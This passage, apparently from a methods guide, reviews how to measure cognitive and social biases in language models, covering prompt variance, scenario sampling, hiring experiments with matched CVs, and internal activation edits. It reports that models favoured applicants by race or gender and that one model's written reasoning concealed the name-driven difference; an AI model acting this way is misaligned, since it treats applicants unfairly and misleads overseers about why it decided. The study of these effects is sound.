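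The error fell as the tests covered more conditions, from 6.28 points with four conditions to 3.80 with nine and 1.85 with all 18. A tester who can't cover all the conditions can therefore still reduce the error a lot by adding a few more.

These figures probably overstate how much breadth would help in a test with matched versions. The scores are shares of stereotyped answers, so a template that makes a model agree with everything directly raises its score. Much of that increase would cancel out in a comparison of control and treatment. Some conditions also use different tasks, such as completing a sentence or rating a claim, so part of the narrow design's error comes from measuring something else. The target is an average over the same 18 conditions, so the simulation can't show how well even the broad tests would predict answers under new conditions. That average also weights all conditions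 equally, regardless of how often real users would create them.

### Error from runs and error from prompts

Pagliaro (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, used a Bias Strength Index to test eight models for eleven biases, with matched control and treatment prompts in several formulations. Pagliaro divided the uncertainty in each result into a statistical part, from the limited number of runs, and a systematic part, from the formulation of the prompts. The systematic part was larger for most of the biases. Sunk-cost effects were weak or negligible in all eight models, and anchoring was weak when the question was about a known fact.

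Many of the larger effects were significant in a mixed-model analysis of individual trials but not in a stricter test that compared whole formulations. The five-scenario example shows how this can happen. A test that uses one average per scenario has only five data points, so an average effect of 0.20 has a p-value of about 0.10. An analysis that treats all 500 trials as independent puts the same effect more than eight standard errors from zero.

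A mixed model falls between these extremes, depending on what it allows to vary. If it lets only the baseline differ between formulations, it can greatly underestimate the uncertainty, and the stricter test deserves more trust. If it also lets the effect differ, the stricter test may have had too few formulations to detect a real bias.

Physicists distinguish statistical from systematic error. Seryakov, a former particle physicist who now studies AI behaviour, writes that they call estimating systematic error "an art", because no general mathematical method exists for it. Testing many formulations helps with part of the task, since a tester can measure how results differ between them, but it doesn't reveal a flaw that all of them share. If a multiple-choice format adds 10 points to every scenario effect, the average will be 10 points too high, while τ and the standard error stay the same.

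In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues measured similar sources of variation outside bias testing. They wrote ten prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle and ran each one 100 times on each of 12 models. An automatic scorer rated the originality of the ideas, and a program counted them. The researchers then used a mixed model to divide the variation in the results among its sources.

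| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Choice of prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Prompts affecting models differently | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The prompt mattered more than three times as much as run-to-run variation for originality, but run-to-run variation mattered eight times as much as the prompt for the number of ideas. One reason may be that each originality score is the mean over all the ideas in an answer, about 48 on average, so much of the randomness cancelled out before the analysis.

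Only four of the ten prompts made minor changes such as typos or a new order. Others added an example, an instruction to avoid obvious ideas or a creative persona, so the 36.4% is not a measure of wording sensitivity. These percentages also do not correspond to τ in a bias test, because they describe variation in the answers, while τ describes variation in the shift between two versions.

Haase and colleagues, Pagliaro, and Gan and colleagues agree that repeating one prompt many times can't show how much the result depends on the prompt. Their work doesn't show that prompts always matter more than chance. Chance seemed to matter more in the results for the number of ideas and in the earlier rewording experiment by Gan and colleagues. A tester therefore needs many prompts and several runs of each.

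### The scenarios behind the average

The standard error formula assumes that the scenarios are a random sample from the population the claim covers, but generated scenarios are not. Frossard and Renaud point out that researchers can treat items as random without having drawn them at random, as long as they could just as well have chosen others. That justifies including τ in the model, but the conclusion still applies only to the kind of scenario the generator wrote, such as the managers' decisions in the dataset from Malberg and colleagues.

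A tester can reduce this gap by defining the population before generating any scenarios. For a customer-service model, the population might be the kinds of request in last month's logs. The tester can then weight the results by how common each kind is. Suppose the effect is 0.10 in questions about bills and 0.40 in questions about cancelling a contract. The plain average is 0.25, but if nine in ten requests are about bills and the rest are about cancelling, the weighted average is 0.13.

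#### Near-duplicates

Fifty scenarios may contain far fewer than fifty independent pieces of evidence. If they come in groups of *m* variants of the same situation, and the true effects within a group have a correlation of ρ (rho), the effective number of scenarios is roughly

$$S_{\text{eff}} = \frac{S}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}$$

Suppose a tester generates ten situations and four small variations of each, and the effects within each group have a correlation of 0.9. The 50 scenarios then provide about as much information as 11 independent ones. With a τ of 0.2 and enough runs to ignore the noise, the standard error is 0.061, but a tester who treated all 50 scenarios as independent would report 0.028. If the correlation is only 0.5, the 50 scenarios are equivalent to about 17 independent ones.

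The same correction applies to large benchmarks. The 1,000 anchoring tests from Malberg and colleagues use each of 200 stories five times. If the effect depended entirely on the story, counting all 1,000 tests as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.2. The five tests of each story use different anchor values, so their results are probably less than perfectly correlated. A tester can estimate the correlation by adding a term for the story to the mixed model, with tests nested within stories.

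#### Domains

Scenarios from the same domain, such as medicine or finance, may also have similar effects because they share vocabulary, duties and stakes. If a tester wants to generalise to new domains, the model needs another term for each domain's deviation from the overall average. With *K* equally represented domains and a spread of γ (gamma) between them, the variance becomes

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\gamma^2}{K} + \frac{\tau^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma^2}{S\,n}$$

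where τ now measures the spread within a domain. In the example with 100 scenarios, suppose the scenarios come from four domains and γ is 0.15. The standard error rises from 0.030 to 0.081, and writing another thousand scenarios in the same four domains would bring it down only to about 0.075. Four domains are also too few to estimate γ reliably.

If the tester only wants to make a claim about those four domains, γ is unnecessary, and reporting a separate average for each domain is simpler and more useful. The same choice arises with models. Results from eight models can support a claim about those eight, but a claim about language models in general has to allow for differences between models. Many models come from the same few companies and share much of their training.

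#### Effects that cancel out

Opposite effects can cancel in the average, as they did in the three unrepaired sunk-cost stories. Suppose stating an applicant's age as 58 lowers the model's rating by 0.3 for half the jobs in a test and raises it by 0.3 for the other half. The average effect is then zero, and τ is 0.3.

The average unsigned shift is not a good substitute, because noise alone would raise it to about 0.18 for an unbiased model with a σ of 0.5 and five paired trials per scenario. A better measure of the typical size, regardless of direction, is

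$$\sqrt{\mu^2 + \tau^2}$$

with τ estimated after removing the noise. It gives 0.3 for the model that reacts to age and zero for the unbiased one.

A large τ with an average of zero is a reason to look for a pattern, but it is not yet evidence of a particular bias. The tester might notice, for example, that the ratings fell for physically demanding jobs and rose for advisory ones. With enough jobs and features to compare, some pattern will appear by chance, so the tester should write new scenarios for both kinds of job and predict whether the ratings will fall or rise in each before running them.

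### What a results table should show

Most of this information fits into a short table, like the one below for a constructed framing test of one model. The test has the same average, spread and noise as the examples above.

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Scenarios | 100, from 100 distinct situations in four domains |
| Paired trials per scenario | 5 |
| Sure option, gain and loss wording | 80% and 60% |
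| Average effect (95% interval) | 20 points (14 to 26) |
| Between-scenario spread τ (95% interval) | 20 points (14 to 27) |
| Likely range for a new scenario in these domains | −20 to 60 points |
| Standard deviation of a single paired trial σ | 50 points |
| Average effect by domain | Business 12, travel 16, household money 19, health 33 (each ±12) |
| Average effect in three neutral rewordings | 18, 20 and 22 points |
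| Unreadable answers, gain and loss wording | 1% and 2% |

The baseline rates show whether a ceiling limited the effect. The domain averages suggest that the effect is stronger in health than in business, but the intervals are too wide to establish by how much. Measuring effects in percentage points avoids the baseline problem of Malberg and colleagues' ratio score.

The easiest way to misread such a table is to confuse the interval for the average with the range for a new scenario. A company checking whether a new version of its model is less biased overall needs the interval for the average, while a doctor who wants to know whether rewording a question could change the model's advice needs the range, preferably calculated from health scenarios alone. A fair summary of this test would be: "In these four domains, loss wording reduced choices of the sure option by 20 points on average (95%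 interval 14 to 26), but the effect in a single scenario could plausibly be anything from a 20-point increase to a 60-point reduction."

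## Testing whether the result holds in realistic settings

Even close agreement among 100 scenarios is weak evidence of how a model behaves in real use if all of them are short vignettes. The model may show no bias in any of them but show one when the prompt is as long and detailed as a real request.

One reason to test in realistic settings is that short items make it easy for a model to avoid a decision. In *Breaking the Benchmark* (2025), eight models chose an answer in only about a quarter to a third of cases on the original short items about social groups. With longer scenarios, the share rose to as much as 61%. A model that abstains shows no bias on the test, but it could show one when a company uses it to screen applicants and requires an answer.

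### A hiring test with and without company details

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports an experiment in which language models read more than a hundred real CVs from information technology and decided whether to interview each applicant. Names and pronouns marked the applicant as Black or White and as male or female, while the rest of the CV stayed the same. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder of discrimination law to a long statement about fairness. Such instructions had worked in earlier studies, and they also worked here when the prompts were short. Averaged over the four instructions, interview rates for matched Black and White applicants differed by at most 2 percentage points in each of the seven models.

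Karvonen and Marks then made the prompt more realistic by adding the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, all seven models favoured Black applicants, by 2 to 12 points. They also favoured female applicants, usually by less. In further versions, Karvonen and Marks instructed the models to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering and to accept only applicants in roughly the top 10%.

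The table shows the average gap in favour of Black applicants for three commercial models and, in brackets, the share of all applicants each model selected for interview.

| Model | Short prompt | Meta's details | Meta's details, reasoning | Meta's details, reasoning, top-10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 1 point (84%) | 9 points (68%) | 2 points (84%) | 8 points (62%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 points (80%) | 8 points (49%) | 0 points (87%) | 7 points (47%) |
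| GPT-4o | 1 point (75%) | 7 points (59%) | 4 points (80%) | 5 points (20%) |

The Claude row shows results for Claude 4 Sonnet, except in the last two columns. Those show Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under the top-10% rule.

The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. Under a milder version of the rule, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 CVs when the name changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case, it accepted a CV under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same CV under the name Todd Baker. It noted both times that the format could be more polished, but counted this against only Baker. Either explanation would have seemed plausible on its own.

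### Which detail made the difference

A model may read a culture text as a statement of what the employer wants. The prompt included an instruction to keep the company's culture and values in mind, which encouraged this reading, and Meta's page mentioned a need for many different voices. Karvonen and Marks tested this explanation by deleting the part of the page about diversity, and the gaps stayed about the same size.

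That weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the remaining text still contained phrases such as "Serve everyone". Texts from General Motors and Palantir led to gaps in the same direction, but those texts also praised diverse views or backgrounds. One of the four instructions provides stronger evidence against the explanation, because a direct order should outweigh a hint in a culture text. It forbade "positive discrimination in favor of historically disadvantaged groups", yet Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o still favoured Black applicants by 7, 11 and 7 points.

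Employer language can also push models the other way. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the wording of job adverts given to six small open models. Adverts that asked for a "seamless cultural fit" or a polished style lowered the scores of non-White candidates. Words such as "competitive" lowered women's scores, although those adverts also had different job titles. So models do seem to infer from an employer's text who is welcome, but that doesn't justify giving a lower score to an equally qualified person.

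The top-10% rule contains no such hint and should lower the interview rates of matched applicants equally. Under this rule, Claude's gap rose from 2 points to 8 and Gemini's from 0 to 7. Gemini's increase may partly reflect a preference that was already there, because a name can change only a close decision, and a model that interviews 87% of applicants, as Gemini did before the rule cut its rate to 47%, makes few close decisions. GPT-4o's rate fell from 80% to 20%, which is equally far from an even split, and its race gap hardly changed. However, its gender gap doubled from 4 to 8 points, so the number of close decisions can't explain everything.

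The same reasoning explains only part of the effect of Meta's details. If each model had favoured Black applicants as strongly in the short prompt as it did with those details, measured in log odds, the higher interview rates would have reduced the gap to about 5 points in all three models. The actual gaps were 0 to 1 point, so the company details probably strengthened the preference itself.

Karvonen and Marks never tested the rule without a company text. A crossed design, which tests every combination of the two, would separate their effects. An extra condition with an equally long but irrelevant text, such as a parking policy, would show whether length alone changes the answers, since even uninformative sentences can shift them. The model may also be less likely to treat the longer prompt as a test.

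### Removing race and gender inside the model

Instructions had failed, so Karvonen and Marks edited the internal activity of four open models. At each point in the text, a model represents what it has read as a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. They compared the average activity for texts about Black and White people, and the difference between the averages gave a direction for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. While a model read a CV, they changed its activity *v* to

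$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

Here *u* is the direction for race, scaled to length 1, and ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ measures how far the activity *v* lies along it. *b* is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves the activity for every applicant to that midpoint along *u* and leaves the rest unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied it for both race and gender, at every layer of the model and every word or piece of a word.

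With Meta's details, the average race gaps in the four models were 2, 4, 10 and 12 points before the edit and all below 1 point after it. The edit worked on these real CVs even though its directions came from a separate set of artificial scenarios. It also worked when the CV had no name but listed membership of a college's alumni network. Without the edit, the models favoured graduates of two historically Black colleges over graduates of two mostly White ones by up to 8 points. With it, the largest average gap was about 2 points.

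The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In Gemma 3 12B, it closed the gap in interview rates by raising the rate from 48% to 67% for White applicants and from 59% to 67% for Black applicants. An employer would have to check whether the more lenient model still picked the right people. The method requires access to a model's internal activity, which customers of commercial models don't have.

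### Newer models and real job adverts

Later studies with newer models found smaller gaps. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 matched pairs of applicants for some 6,000 real job adverts. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, favoured White applicants by 2.1 points. Later models either favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points, or showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap for race or gender. But the prompts gave only the company, job title, place and date from each advert, and the models answered with one word. The gaps could therefore be smaller because the models were newer or because the prompts didn't include a description of the company's culture.

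*Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues, 2026) used 572 real CVs and 11 full job descriptions. The models rated each applicant on seven criteria, such as skills and experience, and a program combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Neither GPT-6 Luna nor GPT-6.1 Sol showed a significant effect of gender, ethnicity or origin on the average score. Judging by how much Luna's scores varied between runs, a sample of this size should be enough to detect an average shift of roughly half a point to a point. This is good evidence that any average effect was small in this setting, though the fixed criteria may have left less room for bias than a simple yes-or-no decision would.

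The shortlists were much less stable than the average scores. When the models scored the same CVs again, about 30% of Luna's top five and 18% of Sol's changed. Adding a name or a line about the applicant's background changed 25% to 50% of Luna's shortlist and 4% to 15% of Sol's. Much of that change was therefore probably due to instability rather than discrimination.

### Short tests against realistic writing tasks

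A short test that detects a bias may still not show which model is least biased in use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared three short tests of gender and occupation with three writing tasks, using seven models that are now long out of date. One short test asked whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". The other two measured how likely a male or female word was to follow a fragment such as "accountant is". In the writing tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about children who grow up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for English learners.

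Lum and colleagues scored the writing with the same three measures as the short tests: how closely the characters' genders matched stereotypes, how far each occupation was on average from an even split between men and women, and the overall excess of men. The last measure can be zero despite strong stereotypes, because mostly male and mostly female occupations cancel out.

Among the three Llama 2 models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three short tests. In the writing tasks, it was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of task and measure. Picking a model at random would identify the least biased one in three of the nine, on average. The pattern was similar for the four PaLM models.

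The writing tasks also ranked the models differently from one another, so replacing a short test with a single realistic task would not have solved the problem. Wording may explain part of this difference, because each task used only one prompt, which did not come from real users. With three or four models in each family, a few close scores can also change the order. But Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, where widely used methods ranked the same models differently.

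### When a different answer is the right one

In *Contextual StereoSet*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) varied the setting of questions from StereoSet, an older benchmark. The model chose which of three options, one stereotyped, one anti-stereotyped and one unrelated, most people would consider typical. An introduction specified the place, the year, the style of conversation and the kind of observer. Six models answered each of 50 questions in 360 such contexts, and eight model runs covered 4,229 questions in fewer contexts.

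In the smaller set, describing the observer as someone unlike the user raised the share of stereotyped answers by 13 points in DeepSeek v3.2 and 12 in Grok 4.1, but by almost nothing in Claude Haiku 4.5. Setting the question in 1990 instead of 2030 raised it by up to 9 points, and presenting it as gossip by up to 7. Gossip had the opposite effect in some Llama and Mistral models in the larger set. In the three models that were compared with and without the added contexts, the contexts lowered the share of stereotyped answers by 2 to 8 points on average.

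Basu and Chakraborty point out that a model should adapt to its setting, so sensitivity to context is not a fault in itself. They worry about three patterns: cues that bring out stereotypes a model otherwise avoids, a return to past prejudices, and different answers for different audiences. They propose choosing a model with low sensitivity to any condition that will vary in use, such as place.

That rule is too strict because it also penalises correct changes. The correct answer to a question about what most people considered typical may well be more stereotyped for 1990 than for 2030. In the study's hiring example, GPT-3.5 picked a candidate with a degree from Howard, a historically Black university, in 20% of cases for 2024 and 2% for 1985. But the question was whom most hiring managers would prefer, so the lower figure for 1985 could be historically accurate. The observer effect is harder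 to defend, since what most people consider typical doesn't depend on who is listening.

It helps to ask first whether a question is about facts or about what to do. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) separates descriptive questions, which have a reasonably objective answer, from normative ones, where the right treatment of groups depends on values. For a descriptive question, the tester can check the answer against evidence about the scenario's place and time. For a decision, the tester should write down before the test what each change in the context ought to affect, then measure the average rate over both groups and the gap between matched applicants. The average rate may change for good reasons, but the gap should change only if the context makes group membership itself relevant.

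When the prompt included details about Meta, Claude 4 Sonnet's average interview rate fell from 84% to 68%. That may be sensible, because Meta can be more selective than an unnamed employer. The gap between matched applicants also rose from 1 to 9 percentage points, which nothing in the context justified. The same distinction between a change in the average rate and a change in the gap applies to other changes in the scenario.

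| Change in the context | Proper response | Sign of bias |
|---|---|---|
| The employer wants only the top 10% | Interview rates fall equally for matched applicants | The gap between matched applicants grows |
| The company values teamwork | Applicants with evidence of teamwork gain | Applicants with certain names gain on the same CV |
| The job requires fluent Spanish | Applicants who list Spanish gain | Hispanic names gain although every CV lists the same languages |
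| The question is about hiring in 1985 | The answer matches the historical record | Advice about hiring today follows the pattern of 1985 |
| A scholarship is open only to women | Men are ineligible | Irrelevant traits of the eligible women change their ranking |

Some of these judgements are open to dispute, especially when an employer or a law allows measures that favour a disadvantaged group. The tester should then state the rule in the prompt and test whether the model follows it. Group membership should matter in some scenarios, so that a model can't pass by always ignoring it. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) uses two scores for this purpose, one for recognising cases that justify different treatment and one for telling them apart from cases that don't.

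### The trade-off between realism and control

If only one word changes in a short scenario, it is easy to tell what caused a shift in the model's answer, but the shift may not occur in real use. A long, realistic prompt is closer to real use, but each added detail is another possible cause of the shift. Readers may also interpret the added details differently, which makes the scenario harder to check.

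A prompt's length is a poor guide to its effect, because different details can push the answers in opposite directions. Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models*, described students at nine levels of detail and asked six models for advice about them. When the description was vague, labels such as "low-income" shifted the answers by an average of 0.19 points on a scale from 1 to 4. When it included concrete facts such as grades and attendance, the shift was only 0.07. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) likewise reports smaller differences between groups when the prompt includes the person's profession. Models may rely less on labels when they have facts about the person, but Meta's culture text contained nothing about the applicants.

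The task should be realistic too. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed companies that use language models in hiring, then tested how models rank and summarise CVs instead of how they make yes-or-no decisions. When they changed the race or gender that a name suggested, nearly half of the CVs in the top five dropped out. Typos or lost line breaks sometimes had a similar effect, so a realistic task needs neutral edits for comparison just as much as a short vignette does.

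Tests built from real statistics offer a compromise. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) uses artificial applicants for 76 occupations, built from skills, degrees and job histories in large collections of online vacancies and career profiles. The model chose between two applicants, and only the name and graduation date of one applicant varied. The applicants are plausible and reveal no private data, and the tester knows exactly what changed. But the method can't reproduce details that the collections leave out, such as an awkward cover letter or a recruiter's hurried instructions.

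### From short scenarios to real requests

Because no single test offers both full control and full realism, it makes sense to work in three steps.

1. **Start with short, matched scenarios.** They are cheap enough to run in large numbers, and they show whether the bias appears under simple conditions. If it doesn't, the tester should still go on to the next step, since the models in the Meta experiment would have passed here.
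2. **Add realistic details one at a time.** In a hiring test these might be a full job description, a culture text, a selection rule and a request for reasoning. Four details allow 16 combinations, but ten cover the main questions: the short prompt, each detail alone, the full prompt, and the full prompt with each detail removed. Removing details matters because one of them may have an effect only when another is present.
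3. **Test a sample of real requests.** The tester changes only the name or another marker of group membership in each request, and runs both versions several times.

The last step doesn't require a correct answer for each request, because the tester only compares the two versions. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) describes this kind of comparison, in which a chatbot that knows the user's name answers the same request under different names. For hiring tools, Ul Haq and colleagues recommend auditing with real applicant data and repeating the audit whenever the model changes.

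Detecting a small gap requires a large sample. In the study by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 treated the two applicants differently in about 6% of pairs. At that rate, a tester needs about 1,200 independent pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2 percentage points. Real requests also contain other clues to who the original person was. If a CV lists a women's football team, changing only the name from "Anna" to "Thomas" makes the applicant puzzling, so the two versions are no longer a matched pair. The tester has to change such details too or exclude the CV, and should report how many CVs were excluded.

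If a gap appears in real requests but not in the short scenarios, the tester can remove one detail at a time from both versions of the real prompts. This will often show which detail the gap depends on. The tester can then add that detail to a new set of controlled scenarios and check whether it has the same effect there.

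## Evidence from training and from inside the model

A shift that recurs in a hundred stories may have a single cause, such as a general pull toward any number in the prompt. It may also have many small causes that happen to shift answers in the same direction, such as separate habits learned from texts about budgets, prices and salaries. Huang and colleagues argue that a model's answers alone aren't enough to distinguish a stable feature of its computation from sensitivity to particular prompts. A single cause might need only one repair, and a shift with a single cause is more likely to appear in a kind of story nobody has tested. Researchers have looked for causes in the model's training and in its internal activity.

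### Training the same model three times

Language models first learn to predict text using an enormous collection of it (pretraining), then learn from a smaller set of example instructions and answers (fine-tuning). Both stages involve chance. For instance, a number called the random seed determines the order of the examples.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured how much bias scores depend on the random seed, the fine-tuning data and the pretrained model. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which are now long out of date, because the training data and recipes for both are public. They scored 32 biases, including the 30 in Malberg's tests.

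The researchers first fine-tuned each model three times on its usual data, changing only the random seed. To save computing power, they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. These are some of the results for OLMo, on a scale from −1 to +1, where positive scores match the direction seen in humans.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
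| Status quo bias | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| Negativity bias | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| Accuracy on a knowledge test | 45% | 46% | 45% |

All three versions answered the same tests, so the choice of stories can't explain why status quo bias reversed. The variation between seeds is large compared with the biases, though Itzhak and colleagues call it moderate. Across all 32 biases, the standard deviation between seeds averaged 0.10 for OLMo and 0.13 for T5. The average size of a bias, ignoring its direction, was 0.11 for OLMo and 0.09 for T5.

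Averaging the three seeds recovered part of the original pattern. The averages correlated with the scores of the publicly released fine-tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. For about 60% of the biases, most seeds agreed with the released model on whether the score was positive, negative or close to zero. But most of OLMo's matches were scores close to zero. Of the 11 biases that were clearly positive or negative in the released OLMo, only four kept their direction. The less compute-intensive training method may explain some of the mismatches.

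### Exchanging the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on the other's data, again with three seeds. OLMo's usual data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations, while T5's, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. Models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar bias scores if that data determined the biases, while versions of the same pretrained model should have similar scores if pretraining did.

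The table shows how much farther apart models from different groups were, on average, than models from the same group. One comparison used a single score for each bias, and the other used a separate score for each of Malberg's 200 stories.

| Models grouped by | Extra distance, one score per bias | Extra distance, one score per story |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 12% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning data | 4% | 4% |
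| Chance | 1% | 1% |

The pattern was similar in six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. The extra distance in their story scores was 11% between pretrained models and 1% between sets of fine-tuning data.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. Their results suggest that pretraining matters more than the choice of fine-tuning data, but a difference of 12% leaves the groups far from separate. The clearest case of a bias inherited from pretraining is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. For valid arguments, the score was negative in all six retrained versions of OLMo and positive in all six of T5, regardless of the fine-tuning data.

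OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the text they learned from may not be the only reason for the difference. The study also did not repeat the pretraining with new seeds, which would have been very expensive. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) cites a study that did this with other language models. That study found that most runs developed similarly, with some outliers, but it did not examine cognitive biases.

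A tester should therefore treat a bias score as a property of one released model. A claim about a model family or a training method needs evidence from several training runs, just as a claim about a bias needs evidence from several scenarios.

A bias can come from pretraining without being general. A pretrained model could pass on one broad tendency or 200 separate reactions to 200 stories, and its fine-tuned versions would resemble each other either way. Malberg's score depends on the baseline, so the fine-tuned versions might also get similar scores because their control answers are similar.

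Vo and colleagues tested more directly whether general tendencies come from pretraining. For each strong preference of the fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B, they checked whether the pretrained version favoured the same answer. It did for 21% of the preferences that carried over least to new situations and 62% of those that carried over most. This is consistent with general tendencies coming from pretraining, but some questions have one answer that is much more common than the others in ordinary text, as "monarch" may be for butterflies. A model would tend to give such an answer across situations, both before and after fine-tuning.

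Vo and colleagues also report that persistent preferences are harder to remove than fragile ones. Further training on varied answers reduced the share of questions with a persistent preference by 4.5 percentage points and the share with a fragile one by 10.3. But fragile preferences were more common to begin with (25.0% against 10.8%), so both kinds fell by about two-fifths. Changing only the model's standing instructions, however, removed a larger proportion of the fragile preferences (23%) than of the persistent ones (15%).

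### Directions for bias in CogBias

Huang and colleagues looked for biases in the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Their benchmark, CogBias, covers four families of bias. Each test has two matched versions and, in principle, a correct answer that a program can compute. For example, if a question about two people gives too little information, the correct answer is "cannot be determined". But in the judgment family, which uses Malberg's tests, the "correct" answer is whatever the model chose in the control, so the score measures consistency, not accuracy.

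For each prompt, Huang and colleagues recorded the model's activity at the last token in all 80 layers. They took the difference between the average activity for biased and neutral prompts as a direction, much as Karvonen and Marks did for race and gender. Huang and colleagues also trained probes to classify prompts as biased or neutral from the activity.

In Huang and colleagues' first attempt, the neutral prompts contained an extra instruction, such as one to think carefully and consider only the facts. The probes were right more than 99% of the time, even in the earliest layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text. Huang and colleagues concluded that the probes were detecting the instruction, not the bias.

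They therefore rewrote the prompts as contrasting pairs. Both versions opened with "reasoning guidance" about the same mental shortcut and then gave the same task. In the social family, one version called demographic information a useful cue to people's behaviour, and the other said it was not a reliable guide. The probes were still right 94% to 99.8% of the time, depending on the family.

This removed the difference in format, but the two versions now differed in their advice rather than in the bias trigger. A probe could tell them apart by recognising the advice, whether or not the model's answers were biased. Accuracy for the judgment family also averaged 99.8% across the layers, so it must still have been high in the early layers, which was the warning sign in the first attempt.

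Huang and colleagues then altered the activity *h* while the model answered, by subtracting a multiple of the direction *v*:

$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

At the best settings, this reduced the bias score, the share of biased answers, by 26% to 32%. A repeat of the experiment with 100 random directions, at a strength α of 1.5, tested whether the direction mattered. The table shows the fall in the bias score in percentage points.

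| Family | Llama, bias direction | Llama, random | Qwen, bias direction | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 12.1 | 11.1 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Information processing | 11.6 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Social | 11.8 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| Response | 13.0 | 14.5 | 12.0 | 12.2 |

None of the eight differences is statistically significant, and the random directions did slightly better in three cases. A direction from one family also worked about as well on the other families. Huang and colleagues accept that a general disturbance of the model could explain these results. They still see a small, systematic advantage for the learned directions, though the table gives little support for it.

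A strong enough push in any direction may simply disrupt the model's answers. In a preliminary test with ten trivial questions, such as the capital of France, accuracy fell from 100% to 7% at a strength of 0.5 and to zero at 1.0 and above. Llama kept its abilities on 25 benchmarks at a strength of 0.1, but bias fell by only 5% to 9% at that strength. The larger reductions in Llama needed strengths of 1.6 to 3.0.

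### Testing a direction in new stories

A direction found by comparing prompts with and without a trigger may encode the trigger's wording. To rule this out, a researcher can find the direction in one set of cover stories and test it in others that phrase the trigger differently.

| Test | Direction for the wording | Direction for the bias |
|---|---|---|
| New stories, same trigger wording | Detects the trigger | Detects the bias |
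| New stories, new trigger wording | Fails | Detects the bias |
| Same trigger, but the answer doesn't shift | Still detects the trigger | Weak or absent |
| Removing the direction | The shift may remain | The shift shrinks more than with random directions, and control answers stay the same |

Huang and colleagues made only part of this check. Their probes also worked on the fifth of prompt pairs they had held back, and altering the activity worked almost as well on held-back templates as on the others. But they print only one guidance text per family and apparently used it throughout, so a probe that recognised this text would have passed. They also split the prompts by pair rather than by cover story, so the same story could appear in both the training and the held-back prompts. Karvonen and Marks came closer to a full check. They derived their directions from artificial scenarios, and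 these directions still closed the gaps on real CVs.

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, got clearer results for anchoring. They began each of 100 factual question prompts with a sentence about a slot machine showing an irrelevant number. The control prompts replaced the number with a string of X's of the same token length, so a difference in length could not explain the effect. They then ranked the connections inside four small models by how much each contributed to the anchor's effect.

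The connections found with low anchors accounted for nearly as much of the effect of high anchors as the connections found with high anchors did, and vice versa. Random sets of connections accounted for much less. This is good evidence that high and low anchors share a pathway. But every anchor came in the same kind of sentence, so the pathway may be specific to that kind of sentence.

Fine-tuning changed which connections in Qwen 2.5 7B mattered most for the anchoring bias. For low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the pretrained model recovered 92% of the difference between its control and treatment. The top 5% identified in the fine-tuned version recovered only 29% when tested in the pretrained model. A bias can therefore survive fine-tuning even when the most important connections change.

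Wording can have a similar effect. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied simple tasks such as matching a verb to its subject. The templates for this task fell into two groups, and GPT-2 small used almost entirely different connections for each. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that connections found with one variant of a task often don't explain another.

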